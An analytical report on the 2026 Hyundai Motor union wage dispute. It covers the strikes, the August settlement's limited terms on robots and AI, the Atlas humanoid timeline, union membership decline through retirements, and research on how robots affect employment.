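Union delegates agreed on the main demands in Ulsan on 16 April, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Union Demands Even Larger Performance Bonus Than Samsung Union* (2026). By mid-July Hyundai had made three offers.

| Subject | The union's demand | Hyundai's position in July |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly base pay | 149,600 won more | 89,000 won more |
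| Performance pay | 30% of 2025 net profit | 350% of monthly pay, 10 million won and 15 shares |
| Regular bonus | 800% of monthly pay, up from 750% | not a matter for these talks |
| Retirement age | up to 65, in line with the state pension | the law must change first |
| Pay system | full monthly salaries | a joint study |
| AI | guaranteed employment and working conditions | close to a pact on consultation |

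The regular bonus is a standing part of yearly pay, while the two sides negotiate performance pay each year. Hyundai's net profit for 2025 was 10.36 trillion won, so 30% would have been 3.11 trillion won, or about $2 billion. (The June report in Financial News puts both sums ten times too low.) Split among union members alone, that would have been 78 million won each, but the union also wanted to include other employees and the staff of subcontractors inside the plants, so each person would have received less. Kim Pil-soo, a professor of automotive studies at Daelim University, said the union habitually opened with an excessive demand and then settled for the next best thing (설, 2026, *하루 8시간 멈춘 현대차 라인…협력사도 피해 확산 우려*).

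The list also included shorter hours, the reinstatement of dismissed members and the hiring of regular employees to replace people who leave. The hiring demand could restrict Atlas more than the vague item on AI, because Hyundai could no longer use robots to replace workers who retire.

### Why the union wanted monthly salaries

Hyundai has paid its production workers by the hour for nearly 60 years. They earn extra for overtime, nights and weekends, so automation can reduce their income long before anyone loses a job.

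Take a worker who earns 20,000 won an hour and does two eight-hour weekend shifts a month at one and a half times the normal rate. (These figures are only an illustration.)

weekend pay = 16 hours × 30,000 won = 480,000 won a month

If robots let Hyundai build the same number of cars on weekdays, it no longer needs the weekend shifts. The worker keeps the job but loses 480,000 won a month, more than three times the base pay rise the union was asking for.

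According to 설, the union itself made this argument. A monthly salary would solve the problem only if the two sides set it high enough to make up for the lost shifts. If they based it on weekday hours alone, the worker in the example would still be 480,000 won short.

Monthly salaries would also weaken the financial case for robots that the union had described in January. Hyundai saves on hourly pay as soon as people work fewer hours, but it saves on fixed salaries only when someone leaves and isn't replaced, so a robot would take longer to recover its cost. Salaries would not, however, stop the workforce from shrinking through retirement.

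The demand for this protection makes more sense if the union expected robots to come and wanted to settle who would bear the cost. A union that expected to keep them out would have little need for it.

On 8 July, Hyundai and the union agreed to commission research on monthly salaries and then form a joint task force, which would also look at how foreign carmakers pay their staff, according to Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026). They left the final plan to the 2027 talks, Edaily's *현대차 노사, 완전월급제 도입 윤관…노사 공동 TFT서 세부안 논의* (2026) reported.

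### From the first meeting to the strike vote

The talks broke down after 11 rounds. On 12 June the union said management had rejected a package proposal covering pay and its separate demands (Choi, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Company labor union declares breakdown in this year's wage negotiations*). Three days later the union applied to the Central Labor Relations Commission, the state body that must attempt mediation before a union can lawfully strike.

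On 24 June, 37,348 of the 39,668 eligible members voted on whether to strike. Of these, 34,371 voted in favour, or 92% of voters and 86.65% of eligible members. The vote covered the whole list of demands, so it does not show how many members cared about robots. The next day the commission ended mediation because the two sides were too far apart for it to propose a settlement, and the union gained the right to strike.

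Choi Young-il, a representative director of Hyundai Motor, visited the union's office on 29 June and asked the union to resume talks. He pointed to the fall in operating profit in 2025 and a weak first half of 2026, according to *현대차, 노조에 교섭 재개 요청···30일 쟁대위 예정대로* (양, 2026). The talks resumed, but the union also began refusing weekend work. The 15th round failed on 8 July, though the two sides agreed that day to study monthly salaries. The union set its first strikes for the following week.

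### Sixty hours of strikes

Most of the confusion about the length of the strikes comes from the plants running two shifts. When each shift stopped for four hours, each worker lost four hours but the line stopped for eight, and the press reported both figures as the length of that day's strike.

| Dates in 2026 | Stoppage per shift each day | Total per worker | Total for the line |
|---|---|---|---|
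| 13–15 July | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| 20–22 July | 4 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 29–31 July | 4 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 12–13 August | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| 14 August | 6 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| 19–20 August | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| 21 August | 8 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| All strikes | | 60 hours | 120 hours |

These totals match those 최 reported for iNews24 when the dispute ended. They leave out three days on which the union had announced strikes. 황 (2026), in *현대차 노조, 휴가 끝나자 '4일 파업'···하반기 신차·실적 비상*, expected a six-hour stoppage on 18 August, but the two sides held their 16th round of talks that day instead. 황 (2026), in *현대차 노조, 10년 만 전면 파업···임단협 갈등 최고조*, counted 44 hours of strikes per worker by the morning of the 19th, which is right only if nobody struck on the 18th. The union had also planned four-hour stoppages for 24 and 25 August,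 but by then the two sides were negotiating the tentative deal they announced on the morning of the 25th.

The strike on 21 August was the first full-day strike since 2016. 허 (2026) reported in *현대차 노조, 상여금 50% 인상 등으로 10년 만에 하루 전면 파업 진행* that neither shift came to work and that unionised office staff joined in. About 3,000 KMWU members from several companies rallied outside Hyundai Motor Group's headquarters in Seoul.

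Industry estimates put the total loss at 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.5 billion) in sales. On the first day of the strikes, *현대차 노조, 오늘부터 3일간 2시간씩 부분파업 돌입* (설, 2026) gave an estimate of 18.7 billion won per hour of stoppage. Over 120 hours, that comes to 2.24 trillion won, close to the total sales figure.

The vehicle figure is harder to accept. Hyundai said in a booklet for employees, which Money Today obtained, that it had lost 42,510 vehicles in July alone. It gave the length of the July strikes as 60 hours, which was how long the line was stopped, though each worker struck for only 30 hours. If both vehicle figures were right, the August strikes would account for fewer than 13,000 lost vehicles, although they stopped the line for just as long.

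Hyundai probably counted other losses too, such as those from weekend shifts that members refused and strikes at its suppliers. Segye Ilbo's *현대차 노조, 사흘째 부분 파업…부품사도 파업 동참* (2026) reports that a supplier strike on 15 July threatened to hold up some lines in Ulsan for up to eight hours. By Hyundai's method, the summer total could therefore be well above 55,200. But the company can build some of the missing cars later, so not all of them are lost sales.

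The strikes also cost members wages. Hyundai calculated that a skilled worker had lost 1.92 million won, including overtime, by the end of July. If the August strikes cost the same again, the total would be 3.84 million won. Even if the union had won its full demand on base pay, the extra 60,600 won a month over Hyundai's offer would have taken more than five years to cover that loss. Members could recover it sooner only through bonuses or other gains.

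Employees of Hyundai's suppliers had nothing to gain from the dispute. One told 설 that they earned about a third as much as the carmaker's union members and had to stay home without pay when the union went on strike. Kim Pil-soo estimated the total damage, including to suppliers and transport, at no less than three or four times the carmaker's own loss.

### What Hyundai said during the dispute

Management spoke mostly about money and which subjects belonged in the talks. In the booklet, it said it would not bargain over the regular bonus, the retirement age or the reinstatement of dismissed members. It argued that a court had upheld the dismissals and that a later retirement age needed a new law. The bonus was part of the collective agreement, which ran until March 2027. Hyundai said it would consider improving its pay offer if the union dropped these three demands.

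Robots were not among the three subjects that Hyundai refused to discuss. But the same reasoning would have ruled out negotiating a consent clause on robots until 2027, since such a clause would normally belong in the collective agreement too.

Hyundai also told employees that strikes lowered profits and so lowered pay in later years. Its figures only partly support this. Operating profit was 2.4 trillion won both in 2018, when there were strikes, and in 2020, when there were none.

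After the 16th round, Choi Young-il warned of lost wages and said the survival of parts makers was at risk. Lee Jong-cheol, the union's leader, replied that he would return only when working-level talks had produced a better offer (최, 2026, *자동차·철강 '파업 전운'…현대차 10년 만에 전면파업, 포스코는 58년 만에 깨지나*).

The only statement about robots credited to Hyundai during the strikes may have been about monthly salaries instead. On 13 July, a company official told the outlet S-Journal that the two sides had "agreed to jointly research and discuss" the matter and that nobody had made a decision. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (Chan-Hyung Yoo, 2026) presented this as a comment on the robot dispute, but it closely matches the agreement on monthly salaries from five days earlier.

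### Whether this was a strike over robots

Yoo, writing in Lead Economy, called the strike the first over humanoid robots in the world's car industry. Huxiu's headline called it the first war between people and humanoids. Yoo dated the start of the strike to 15 July, but members had first walked out on the 13th. The KMWU held a general strike on the 15th, and some Hyundai members joined it at a rally in Ulsan.

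The claim about the cause is mostly wrong too. A demand about AI was on the list, but Korean reports from the weeks of the strikes name other subjects as the ones that kept the two sides apart:

- On 7 July the two sides were moving closer on pay but remained stuck on the retirement age and new hiring, according to 양 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 임단협 장기화 조짐…14차 교섭 '분수령'*.
- On 19 August 최 listed the main issues as the regular bonus, the dismissed members and the retirement age.
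- On 20 August the union argued in a press release that fixed pay made up only 54.8% of members' wages, so a higher bonus was reasonable. It put the cost of raising the retirement age by two years at no more than 180 billion won a year, which is less than 2% of Hyundai's 2025 net profit.
- On 21 August the KMWU's main demands at the rally in Seoul were a later retirement age, an end to price cuts for parts makers, and bargaining rights for subcontractors' unions with the companies at the top of the supply chain, according to 최 (2026), in *정년은 늘리고, 납품단가는 올려라"⋯현대차 본사앞 3000명 모였다*. Lee Jong-cheol told the crowd that the strike was about fair reward for members' efforts.

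Hyundai and the union were making progress on the subjects most closely related to robots. Edaily reported that they were near a pact on AI a week before the first strike, and they agreed to study monthly salaries on the day the talks failed. If robots had been the main obstacle, these subjects would have been the hardest to settle.

The union had also struck over pay and the retirement age in September 2025, four months before Hyundai announced its plan for Atlas, so it would probably have struck in 2026 even without that plan.

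There was no Atlas in Korea when the strikes began, and Financial News reported that day that Hyundai had not decided whether to use humanoids at its Korean plants. Yoo, however, wrote that the union opposed a plan to put the robot on "the production line", and Lee Min-hyung wrote that Hyundai would use it on major lines "here and abroad". The first members to lose work to Atlas might not have been Hyundai employees. Park Sang-man said that many of Hyundai's subcontractors do the parts sequencing shown in its demonstration.

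Some Korean journalists did see robots as central. Lee Min-hyung called automation a "new core agenda" and wrote that the union was threatening to walk out unless Hyundai accepted its demand on AI. Newspim's *완성차 하투, 임금보다 '미래 일감' 요구…AI·로봇이 바꾼 노사협상* (2026) argued that carmakers' unions were now fighting more for work after automation than for pay. This view has some merit, because a worker who expects fewer jobs after 2028 has more reason to want guaranteed hiring, a later retirement age and a fixed salary. The robots may have made old demands more urgent without being the subject of the dispute.

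*Will Hyundai Motor's Labor Union Be Able to Strike*, a column in The Asia Business Daily, similarly argued that the dispute was still mainly about the size of bonuses, even though the union had called robots "absolutely unacceptable". The column criticised the union for this and warned that every strike gives management another reason to automate, and that by 2036 a walkout would no longer stop the lines. That may be true of a plant where robots do most of the work. In 2026 the union could still stop every line in Ulsan, which gave it more bargaining power than it might have later, and it was using most of that power on pay and retirement.

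The union at Kia, Hyundai's sister company, had asked for a guarantee of total employment and mandatory consultation whenever the company introduced new machines, according to Financial News' *We Want 30% of Net Profit* (2026). This was a more specific demand about automation than the Hyundai union's item on AI, yet the Kia union held no strikes in July and set its first for 26 August. It had other reasons to wait, as it had gone five years without a strike and usually watched Hyundai's talks before settling its own. By mid-August Kia was also offering its workers more than Hyundai was, with a 95,000 won rise in base pay and 45 shares each.

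## What the August 2026 settlement gave the union on robots

The union reached a tentative wage deal with Hyundai on 25 August, without winning the veto over robots that it had claimed in January. According to published accounts of the deal, the company promises to share information about new technology and to discuss employment when it starts new businesses. The union agreed that Hyundai needs robots to survive.

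Members voted on the settlement on 31 August, and the union announced the result the next day. According to 최 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*, 31,166 of the 39,638 members took part, with 19,183 (61.55%) in favour, 11,914 against and 69 invalid votes, so the yes votes came to 48.4% of the whole membership. In June, nearly 87% of the membership had voted to strike.

### The pay terms

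Monthly base pay rises by 100,000 won, which includes automatic raises for length of service. Employees also receive performance pay of 400% of monthly pay plus 12.7 million won, 15 Hyundai shares and 500,000 won in welfare points. From 2027 the summer holiday allowance goes up by 200,000 won to 1 million won.

The lump sum was 12.7 million won, though some English reports give 12.5 million. *Hyundai Motor Reaches Tentative Labor-Management Agreement* (Lee Yunhwa, 2026) reports that Hyundai raised the lump sum from 12.2 million to 12.7 million won between its last two offers, and the business site The Investor took the same total from Hyundai's own statement. The 12.5 million figure appears in a Yonhap story that The Korea Times ran as *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026), and *Hyundai Motor reaches tentative wage deal with union* (Vimal, 2026) repeats it, citing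 Yonhap. The Yonhap story also misstates the union's membership as 400,000 instead of 40,000.

### The terms on robots

Reuters saw the agreement, so its report, which AsiaOne carried as *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026), is probably the closest to the original wording. On the union's demand for job security against AI, the two sides agreed to discuss employment when Hyundai rolls out "new businesses". Most other accounts follow a statement from Hyundai, which describes broader commitments:

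- Hyundai and the union both regard physical AI and robotics as essential to the company's competitiveness and survival.
- Hyundai will share information openly about new projects and how it is carrying them out.
- The two sides will respond together to changes in the industry.
- They will also work together on productivity, manufacturing competitiveness and better "labor systems", in the words of The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*.

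The company's clearest gain is the two sides' statement that robots are essential. In January the union wrote that workers would not welcome Atlas under any circumstances. The Korean reports by iNews24 and by 함 (2026), in *현대차 임협 111일만 극적 봉합…'파업 손실' 털고 미래차 전환 속도*, both use the word *pilsu*, which means "essential". Financial News' *Hyundai Motor labor and management reach tentative wage agreement after 111 days* (2026) uses "unavoidable" instead, which would be a more grudging admission. Hyundai can cite the statement if the union ever refuses all robots at Ulsan. However, the published terms do not mention Atlas or settle which jobs robots may do in Korea.

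The promise to share information amounts to a right to be notified, but the published terms set no deadline. Hyundai could therefore keep the promise by telling the union about a robot after ordering it. The union still has a specific promise to cite if it learns of the company's plans from a trade show again.

The promise to discuss employment goes a step further, to consultation, but it covers only the effects on jobs, not the decision to bring in a machine. It may not cover Atlas at all, because using a robot to sort parts in an existing Ulsan plant may not count as a new business in the way that a battery plant would. The reference to new business may come from the pact that Edaily reported in July, which also covered in-house battery production and hydrogen fuel cells. If the two sides signed that pact as part of the settlement, the union can also expect consultation on the introduction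 of AI, but accounts of the August deal do not mention the pact by name.

The meaning of "joint response" is less clear. It could mean a committee in which the union has half the votes, or just a shared intention. The published terms include no committee, vote or way of breaking a deadlock, so they don't give the union a right to joint decisions. The union also promised to work for higher productivity, which could itself lead to job losses.

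### How the deal compares with the union's demands

| What the union had demanded or complained about | What the published terms contain | Right gained |
|---|---|---|
| No robot without an agreement (January) | no consent rule | none |
| Management deciding alone (January) | information on new businesses and technology | notice |
| Georgia taking work from two Korean plants (January) | nothing | none |
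| Joint talks on job insecurity caused by AI (June) | discussion of employment when new businesses start | consultation |
| No use of AI to replace workers (June) | no such promise | none |

The union made its June demands in the eighth round of talks, early that month. Herald Business's *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks* reports that Hyundai answered that it was too early to predict how AI would affect employment, and that existing laws, including the privacy act, already gave enough protection. (A privacy law can limit how a company monitors its staff, but it does not stop it from replacing them.) By August Hyundai had accepted the idea of discussions, at least for new businesses.

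How well the union did therefore depends on which demand it is judged against. *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) said in June that the workers wanted a veto over robots. The August settlement did not give them one, but it did give the union part of what it had asked for in the wage talks, which was less than a veto.

The union did not give up a consent rule either, as far as the published terms show. The collective agreement was not up for renewal, so any say it gives the union over new machines remains in force. The new statement on robots could still hurt the union in a dispute over a vaguely worded clause, because Hyundai could argue that both sides had accepted the need for the technology.

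The joint Employment Stability Committee took up the complaint about Georgia separately. Herald Business reported that the committee held intense discussions on 18 June about moving production of North American exports to the United States. The report gives no volumes or models, but it supports the union's claim in the January letter that such a shift was under way or at least planned.

### The 500 new workers

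Hyundai agreed to hire 200 production workers in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. The Korea Times presented this as a way to ease fears of job losses from robots. *현대차, 2027~2028년 기술직 500명 채용···노사 잠정 합의* (이, 2026) instead attributed the hiring to retirements, the need to staff a new plant, and the union's repeated requests for new workers. This explanation fits the history better, because Hyundai had promised 800 hires in the 2023 deal, long before it had a production model of Atlas.

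The number is also small relative to the decline in the union's membership, which fell by about 9,100 between December 2021 and August 2026, or roughly 1,950 a year, despite Hyundai's hiring in that period. At that rate, membership falls by 500 in about three months. Hyundai can also fill posts with retired workers, whom it has rehired on fixed-term contracts since 2019. Critics say this programme could reduce its need for new permanent staff.

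The promise to hire 500 people does not limit how many jobs robots may take over. The published terms set no minimum for the total workforce, so Hyundai could hire all 500 and still reduce its workforce by leaving other posts empty. The promise also ends in 2028, just as Atlas is due to start regular work.

### The rebuilding of Plant 1 and Line 42

Hyundai will be recruiting outsiders while some of its own workers need new posts, which is the best reason to see the 500 jobs as a real concession. 함 and iNews24 both pointed this out. The company plans to rebuild part of its Ulsan complex, and demolition of Plant 1 and Line 42 begins in September 2027, when it is due to be recruiting the first 200. Workers there will have to move, and the June agreement gives them priority in three rounds of regular transfers.

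The rebuilding could eventually lead to a smaller workforce. The work should take about 40 months, which puts the reopening around January 2031. If the retirement age is still 60, everyone born in 1970 or earlier will have reached it by then. The oldest workers, born from 1966 to 1968, get the highest priority for transfers, but they couldn't use their right to return to the rebuilt plant unless the retirement age rises.

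If too few people return, Hyundai will make up the shortfall through transfers and new hires. The size of the shortfall depends on how many workers the new plant needs. Hyundai is designing it to build several models on flexible lines with more automation, and some union members told Herald Business they feared this would lead to job cuts. Hyundai has not announced plans to use Atlas there. But the plant would open soon after the robot is due to be ready for assembly work, and it is easier to design a rebuilt factory around new machines than to adapt one already in use.

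The union has firmer procedural rights over the rebuilding than the August terms give it over robots. Hyundai must explain each phase to the union, including equipment installation and testing, follow collective bargaining procedures, and consult the union on when to stop making the current models. The published account does not mention a right to refuse particular equipment.

### How each side read the deal

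Judging by the press accounts, Hyundai emphasized the robot terms more than the union did. Its statement featured them prominently, and 함 thought the deal was significant because it put a joint response to changes in manufacturing into writing. Lee Yunhwa described the other terms more fully and included a picture of the union's newsletter on the deal, but did not mention robots. Lee reported that, according to the union, the ten damages cases Hyundai is dropping total 21.37 billion won.

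Lee also reported an agreement on the basic rights of indirectly employed workers, a subject Hyundai had refused to discuss in June. The article does not give the agreement's terms. They could matter for the first jobs Atlas affects, which include parts sequencing, because subcontractors do some of that work.

Both sides got less from the settlement than 권 and 황 suggested in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (2026), where they described it as an odd compromise that exchanged the pace of change in the factory for job security. The 500 new jobs do not secure the nearly 40,000 existing ones, and the published terms do not address how fast Hyundai may automate.

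The union estimated that the whole deal was worth 40.84 million won per member, according to the American edition of Herald Business in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026). World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026) questions such estimates, noting that the union valued the 2024 deal at more than 50 million won per member, while a company insider put it at about 10 million.

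The World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist outlet hostile to union leaderships, complained mainly that the union had settled for promises. It noted that the hires would come later and contrasted them with the nearly 10,000 jobs it said Hyundai had cut in a decade. It also said the base pay rise was close to an earlier company offer, which it put at 80,000 won. By its fourth offer, Hyundai had in fact reached 98,000 won, so the final offer added only 2,000 won a month.

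The same article attributes the no votes and abstentions to a loss of faith in the union after weeks of partial strikes, but it quotes no members. Members may have had other reasons, since the deal did not raise the regular bonus and made a later retirement age depend on a new law. As in 2023, they voted on the whole package, so the result does not measure discontent over robots.

### Kia's deal

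Kia and its union reached a tentative deal later on 25 August, the day before the union's first planned strike. The cash terms matched Hyundai's once the separate payments are added up: 100,000 won more in monthly base pay, 400% of monthly pay and 12.7 million won. Kia's workers also got 47 Kia shares each. Their union reached these terms without striking, though it may have benefited from the pressure that the Hyundai strikes put on the group.

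iNews24 reported a separate accord in which Kia and its union promised to respond jointly to industrial change and to "strive" to turn stronger competitiveness into secure jobs. That is much weaker than the employment guarantee the Kia union had asked for, so its more specific demand on automation does not seem to have produced a firmer result than the Hyundai union's. By 7 September all five Korean carmakers had settled for the year, according to Financial News (2026).

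### What the two sides put off

Hyundai and the union postponed the regular bonus increase to the 2027 collective bargaining, when the final plan for monthly salaries is also due.

If the law changes, the retirement age will rise from 60 to 65, and Hyundai will not extend its "wage peak" system, under which older workers take lower pay in the years before they retire. The settlement sets no date for the increase. Management also agreed to further, more conciliatory talks about the dismissed members, but the published terms do not include a promise to reinstate any of them.

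Hyundai and the union have also still not agreed on pay during the rebuilding at Ulsan. The union wants Hyundai to protect members' jobs and wages throughout, extend paid leave and limit transfers made without the union's agreement. Management says that paid leave for the whole period would cost too much and disrupt production. A union official told Herald Business that Kia had guaranteed up to two years of paid leave in a deal over a new factory, and warned that the terms for Plant 1 would set the standard for later rebuilding at Ulsan.

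The 2027 renewal of the collective agreement is the union's next regular chance to bargain for the consent rule it announced in January. Under the labour ministry's September guidelines, Hyundai could decline to negotiate over the decision to use robots. But the company will want the union's cooperation that year, because it cannot tear down Plant 1 and Line 42 until it has moved the workers out.

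## Whether job losses can be seen by December 2026

In January 2026, the union forecast "employment shocks" if robots entered the workplace. By early December, none had done so in Korea, and Atlas had not begun regular work in any car factory, so it could not yet have caused those shocks. The union's membership had already fallen by a fifth in six years, mainly because Hyundai did not replace most retirees.

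### Atlas at the end of 2026

Hyundai Motor Group began fully operating its training centre at the Georgia plant on 22 September, after a pilot that started in June. In *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*, Lee Min-hyung (2026) reported that Atlas was learning to prepare materials for logistics and to sort parts into assembly order, the job it is due to start in 2028. The group plans to make the centre about ten times as large in 2027 by adding a separate building.

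Boston Dynamics showed some of this training in a documentary made with Hyundai and Bloomberg Media Studios. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes the robot bending down beside a car, gripping a wheel and tyre with both arms and lifting them. It also carries parts between workbenches and moves around the car alongside another Atlas, while researchers beside it check every movement on monitors. The companies chose the footage, so it is better evidence of what Atlas is practising than of how fast or reliably it works.

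The same article reports that the group has already built an American factory that can make 30,000 robots a year. This is almost certainly wrong, because nine days earlier a company official told Lee Min-hyung that the group was still planning the factory.

The timetable has barely changed since January. 권 (2026), in *공급망 구축부터 고난도 작업까지···2030 아틀라스 청사진 나왔다*, set it out at the end of October:

| Year | Plan |
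|---|---|
| 2026 | build the first production models and set up a supply chain |
| 2027 | finish preparing the main components for mass production |
| 2028 | start regular work at the American car plant |
| 2030 | move from carrying parts to precise assembly |

In January, an executive also told investors to expect a small trial in Georgia at the end of 2026. On 17 November, The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) still described Atlas as learning and testing car-making tasks at the training centre.

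That article was mainly about the first tests of Atlas outside the car industry, which the chipmaker GlobalFoundries will host at its main sites from early 2027. The tests are meant to find out which tasks the robot could do there and what the customer would need before using it, although the headline used the word "deployed". Two days later, 권 reported that nobody had yet settled the tasks or a date for commercial use.

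GlobalFoundries has used Boston Dynamics' four-legged inspection robot, Spot, in Vermont for more than four years, and two Spots in Singapore have made over 90,000 inspections since April with a 99% success rate. Spot's record is a poor guide to how Atlas will do, because walking around and looking at equipment is much easier than picking up parts and putting them in the right place.

### The 25,000 robots and the missing date for Korea

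At an event for investors in May, the group presented a plan to put about 25,000 robots into Hyundai and Kia plants. Lee Min-hyung writes that all of them will be Atlas robots and that the group will deploy them worldwide "over the next few years". Herald Business reports a total of more than 25,000 robots "including the Atlas model", so some may be other machines.

On either reading, the plan is too big for the Georgia site alone. Hyundai expects to employ about 11,500 people there once the site has expanded, and 25,000 robots would outnumber them by more than two to one. Most of the robots would have to go elsewhere, and some would probably go to Korea, because Hyundai and Kia build so many of their cars there.

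The total of 25,000 robots also implies that Atlas will do much more than sort parts, since Goldman Sachs estimates that only about 9,000 people do that job at the two carmakers. Unless Atlas turns out to be far slower than a person, the group must expect most of the robots to do assembly work.

Hyundai has still not given a date for deploying Atlas in Korea. During the July strikes, Darth Sahara (2026), in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими* on the Russian technology site iXBT, cited the company as saying that the first Atlas robots would appear only at the American plant, in 2028, and that the union's current demands concerned pay and working conditions. Investors had hoped for more detail, but on 26 August, the day after the tentative wage deal, Hyundai again confirmed only the 2028 start in Georgia, according to 김 (2026) in *'아틀라스' 상용화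 청사진 제자리...현대차 "2028년 HMGMA 배치"만 재확인*.

Tsai (2026) reported in *Hyundai creates RX team to accelerate Atlas humanoid robot production* that the group set up a team in October to oversee its robot strategy worldwide and speed up the production and sale of Atlas. A faster programme could lead to earlier deployment in Korea, but in early December the union was still objecting to a deployment that Hyundai had not announced.

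### Where the union's members went

The number of members entitled to vote is a fairly exact measure of the union's size. *Hyundai Motor Freezes Wages for First Time in 11 Years* (Kim) gives the count for 2020, and *Hyundai Motor Labor and Management Conclude Wage Negotiations Without Strikes* (Choi) gives the count for 2022.

| Vote | Members | Change since the vote above |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 49,598 | |
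| July 2022 | 46,413 | −3,185 |
| August 2026 | 39,638 | −6,775 |

The union lost 9,960 members, or 20%, in just under six years. It lost about 1,750 a year before July 2022 and about 1,650 a year after, so the decline did not speed up as Hyundai got closer to using humanoids.

Retirement can explain almost all of it. Asia Economy's *By 2030, 20% of Employees Will Leave*, which uses union figures, reports that about 12,000 people retired between 2017 and 2023, an average of 1,700 a year. Another 16,154 were due to retire between 2024 and 2030, or 2,300 a year. At those rates, about 11,800 people would have retired between the votes of September 2020 and August 2026.

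Hyundai replaced only some of the production workers who left. Asia Economy's *Hyundai Motor to Hire 500 More for 'Kingsanjik' Next Year* reports that the company hired 400 production workers in 2023 and 800 in 2024, with 800 more proposed for 2025.

expected fall = 11,800 retirements − 2,000 hires = 9,800

actual fall = 49,598 − 39,638 = 9,960

The data are too rough to justify such a close match. People do not retire at an even rate, the 2025 hires were still only an offer when the newspaper reported them, and some members leave the union for other reasons, such as a new job. But the sum leaves little room for large-scale dismissals.

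Union members fell from 71% of Hyundai's employees in 2019 to 63% in 2022, so employment outside the union held up better than membership did. Jang Jaehoon forecast at CES that robots would probably mean more jobs. That could likewise come true through growth in offices and laboratories while the number of people on the production line continues to fall.

### How a workforce shrinks without dismissals

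If 2,300 people retire in a year and the company hires 800, its workforce shrinks by 1,500 without any dismissals. The loss falls on the people who would otherwise have got those jobs. They don't know they would have been hired, and they have no union to strike for them.

Hyundai and its union have argued about whether to replace retiring workers since before the group bought Boston Dynamics. Woo's *Hyundai Motor Labor and Management, Dongchaeimong* reported a scenario in which the company would need 20% to 40% fewer production workers by 2025 because of electric cars and other industry changes. More than 14,000 people, about 30% of the production workforce, were due to retire by then. The union wanted Hyundai to replace them, but Hyundai did not want to hire. The fall in union membership since 2020 is at the low end of the 20% to 40% range, so a decline of this size was foreseeable without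 humanoids.

Union membership is already set to fall further. If workers keep retiring at 2,300 a year and Hyundai hires only the 500 it promised in August, the union will have about 35,000 members at the end of 2028, roughly 12% fewer than at the August vote. By then Atlas should have worked in Georgia for at most a year. Anyone measuring the robot's effect in Korea will have to subtract this decline first.

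A later retirement age would change the forecast. In November the union again called for a law to raise it from 60 to 65, according to Edaily's *현대차 노조 '65세 정년' 재점화…청년 고용 불똥 튀나* (2026). Employers objected that the change would be expensive as long as pay rises with length of service, and Edaily asked in its headline whether young jobseekers would suffer.

If the retirement age rose to 65 in a single step, hardly anyone at Hyundai would reach it for the next five years. A gradual rise would slow retirements without stopping them. Either way, the company would have fewer vacant jobs to give to robots just as Atlas was due to be ready for assembly work. It would then have to find other work for the people Atlas replaced, hire even fewer young workers, or delay deploying the robots.

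### What earlier robots did to jobs

Economists have studied the robots that factories already use, mostly mechanical arms. The best-known study, *Robots and Jobs* (2020) by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, compared local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007. Weekly Kyunghyang cited Acemoglu in its defence of the union.

They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries before the robots arrived and the pace at which the same industries had adopted robots in Europe. This measure did not depend on local troubles, whereas a count of each area's robots would have, because a struggling factory might buy robots and cut staff for the same reason. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

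Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and Woessner used a similar design for Germany in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), with administrative records that follow individual workers. Robots reduced manufacturing jobs there too, but new jobs in services fully made up for the loss. People who already worked in the affected industries were more likely to stay with their employer, often in a different job at the same plant. Young people entering the labour market were hurt most, because the factories hired fewer of them.

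A newer study of Japan, *Robots and Employment* (2024), instead found that cheaper robots led industries to install more of them and employ more people. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito used differences in robot prices from 1978 to 2017. When welding robots became cheaper than assembly robots, for example, carmakers had more reason to buy robots than makers of electrical machinery, who do less welding.

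The results probably differ partly because robots lower costs, and an industry that can then sell far more goods may need more workers even though each product takes less labour. That would help Hyundai's Korean workers only if Korean plants built the extra cars. Hyundai expected its 2026 growth to come from North America, so any extra jobs might well be in Georgia.

The German study is probably the closest guide to what will happen at Ulsan, because Hyundai also has a strong union and older workers with secure jobs, and often moves people within the company. If Atlas has the same effect as earlier robots, current members will mostly keep their jobs and Hyundai will hire fewer people to replace those who leave.

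Humanoids could break this pattern. An ordinary robot arm does one job in one place, and engineers have to rebuild part of the line around it, so automation is slow enough for much of the job loss to happen through retirements. Atlas should need no such rebuilding and should learn new tasks quickly. In Germany, workers whose tasks robots took over moved to new tasks, which would be harder if a robot could soon learn those too.

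The retirement figures show roughly how much the speed of automation matters. Even if all 9,000 parts sorters at Hyundai and Kia worked for Hyundai in Korea, as many people would retire from the company in only about four years. For the 36,000 people in final assembly, it would take more than 15 years. If Atlas could do most assembly work soon after 2030, retirements could not keep up. All of this assumes that the robot performs as its maker says it will, which nobody has yet shown on a working line.

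### Dismissals, fewer hires and production moved elsewhere

The shock the union forecast could mean dismissals, fewer new jobs or work moving to plants abroad, and the evidence differs for each.

No dismissals because of Atlas had come to light by early December 2026. This is unsurprising, since the robot was still in training on another continent. Hyundai would also have little reason to dismiss people while more than 2,000 a year were leaving on their own. Its history makes dismissals the least likely harm from robots, though they are the one people most readily imagine.

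Hiring is set to fall. Hyundai planned to hire an average of nearly 670 production workers a year from 2023 to 2025, while the August deal promises 500 over 2027 and 2028, or 250 a year. Unless the company hires more than it has promised, it will replace only about one in nine of the people who retire in those two years.

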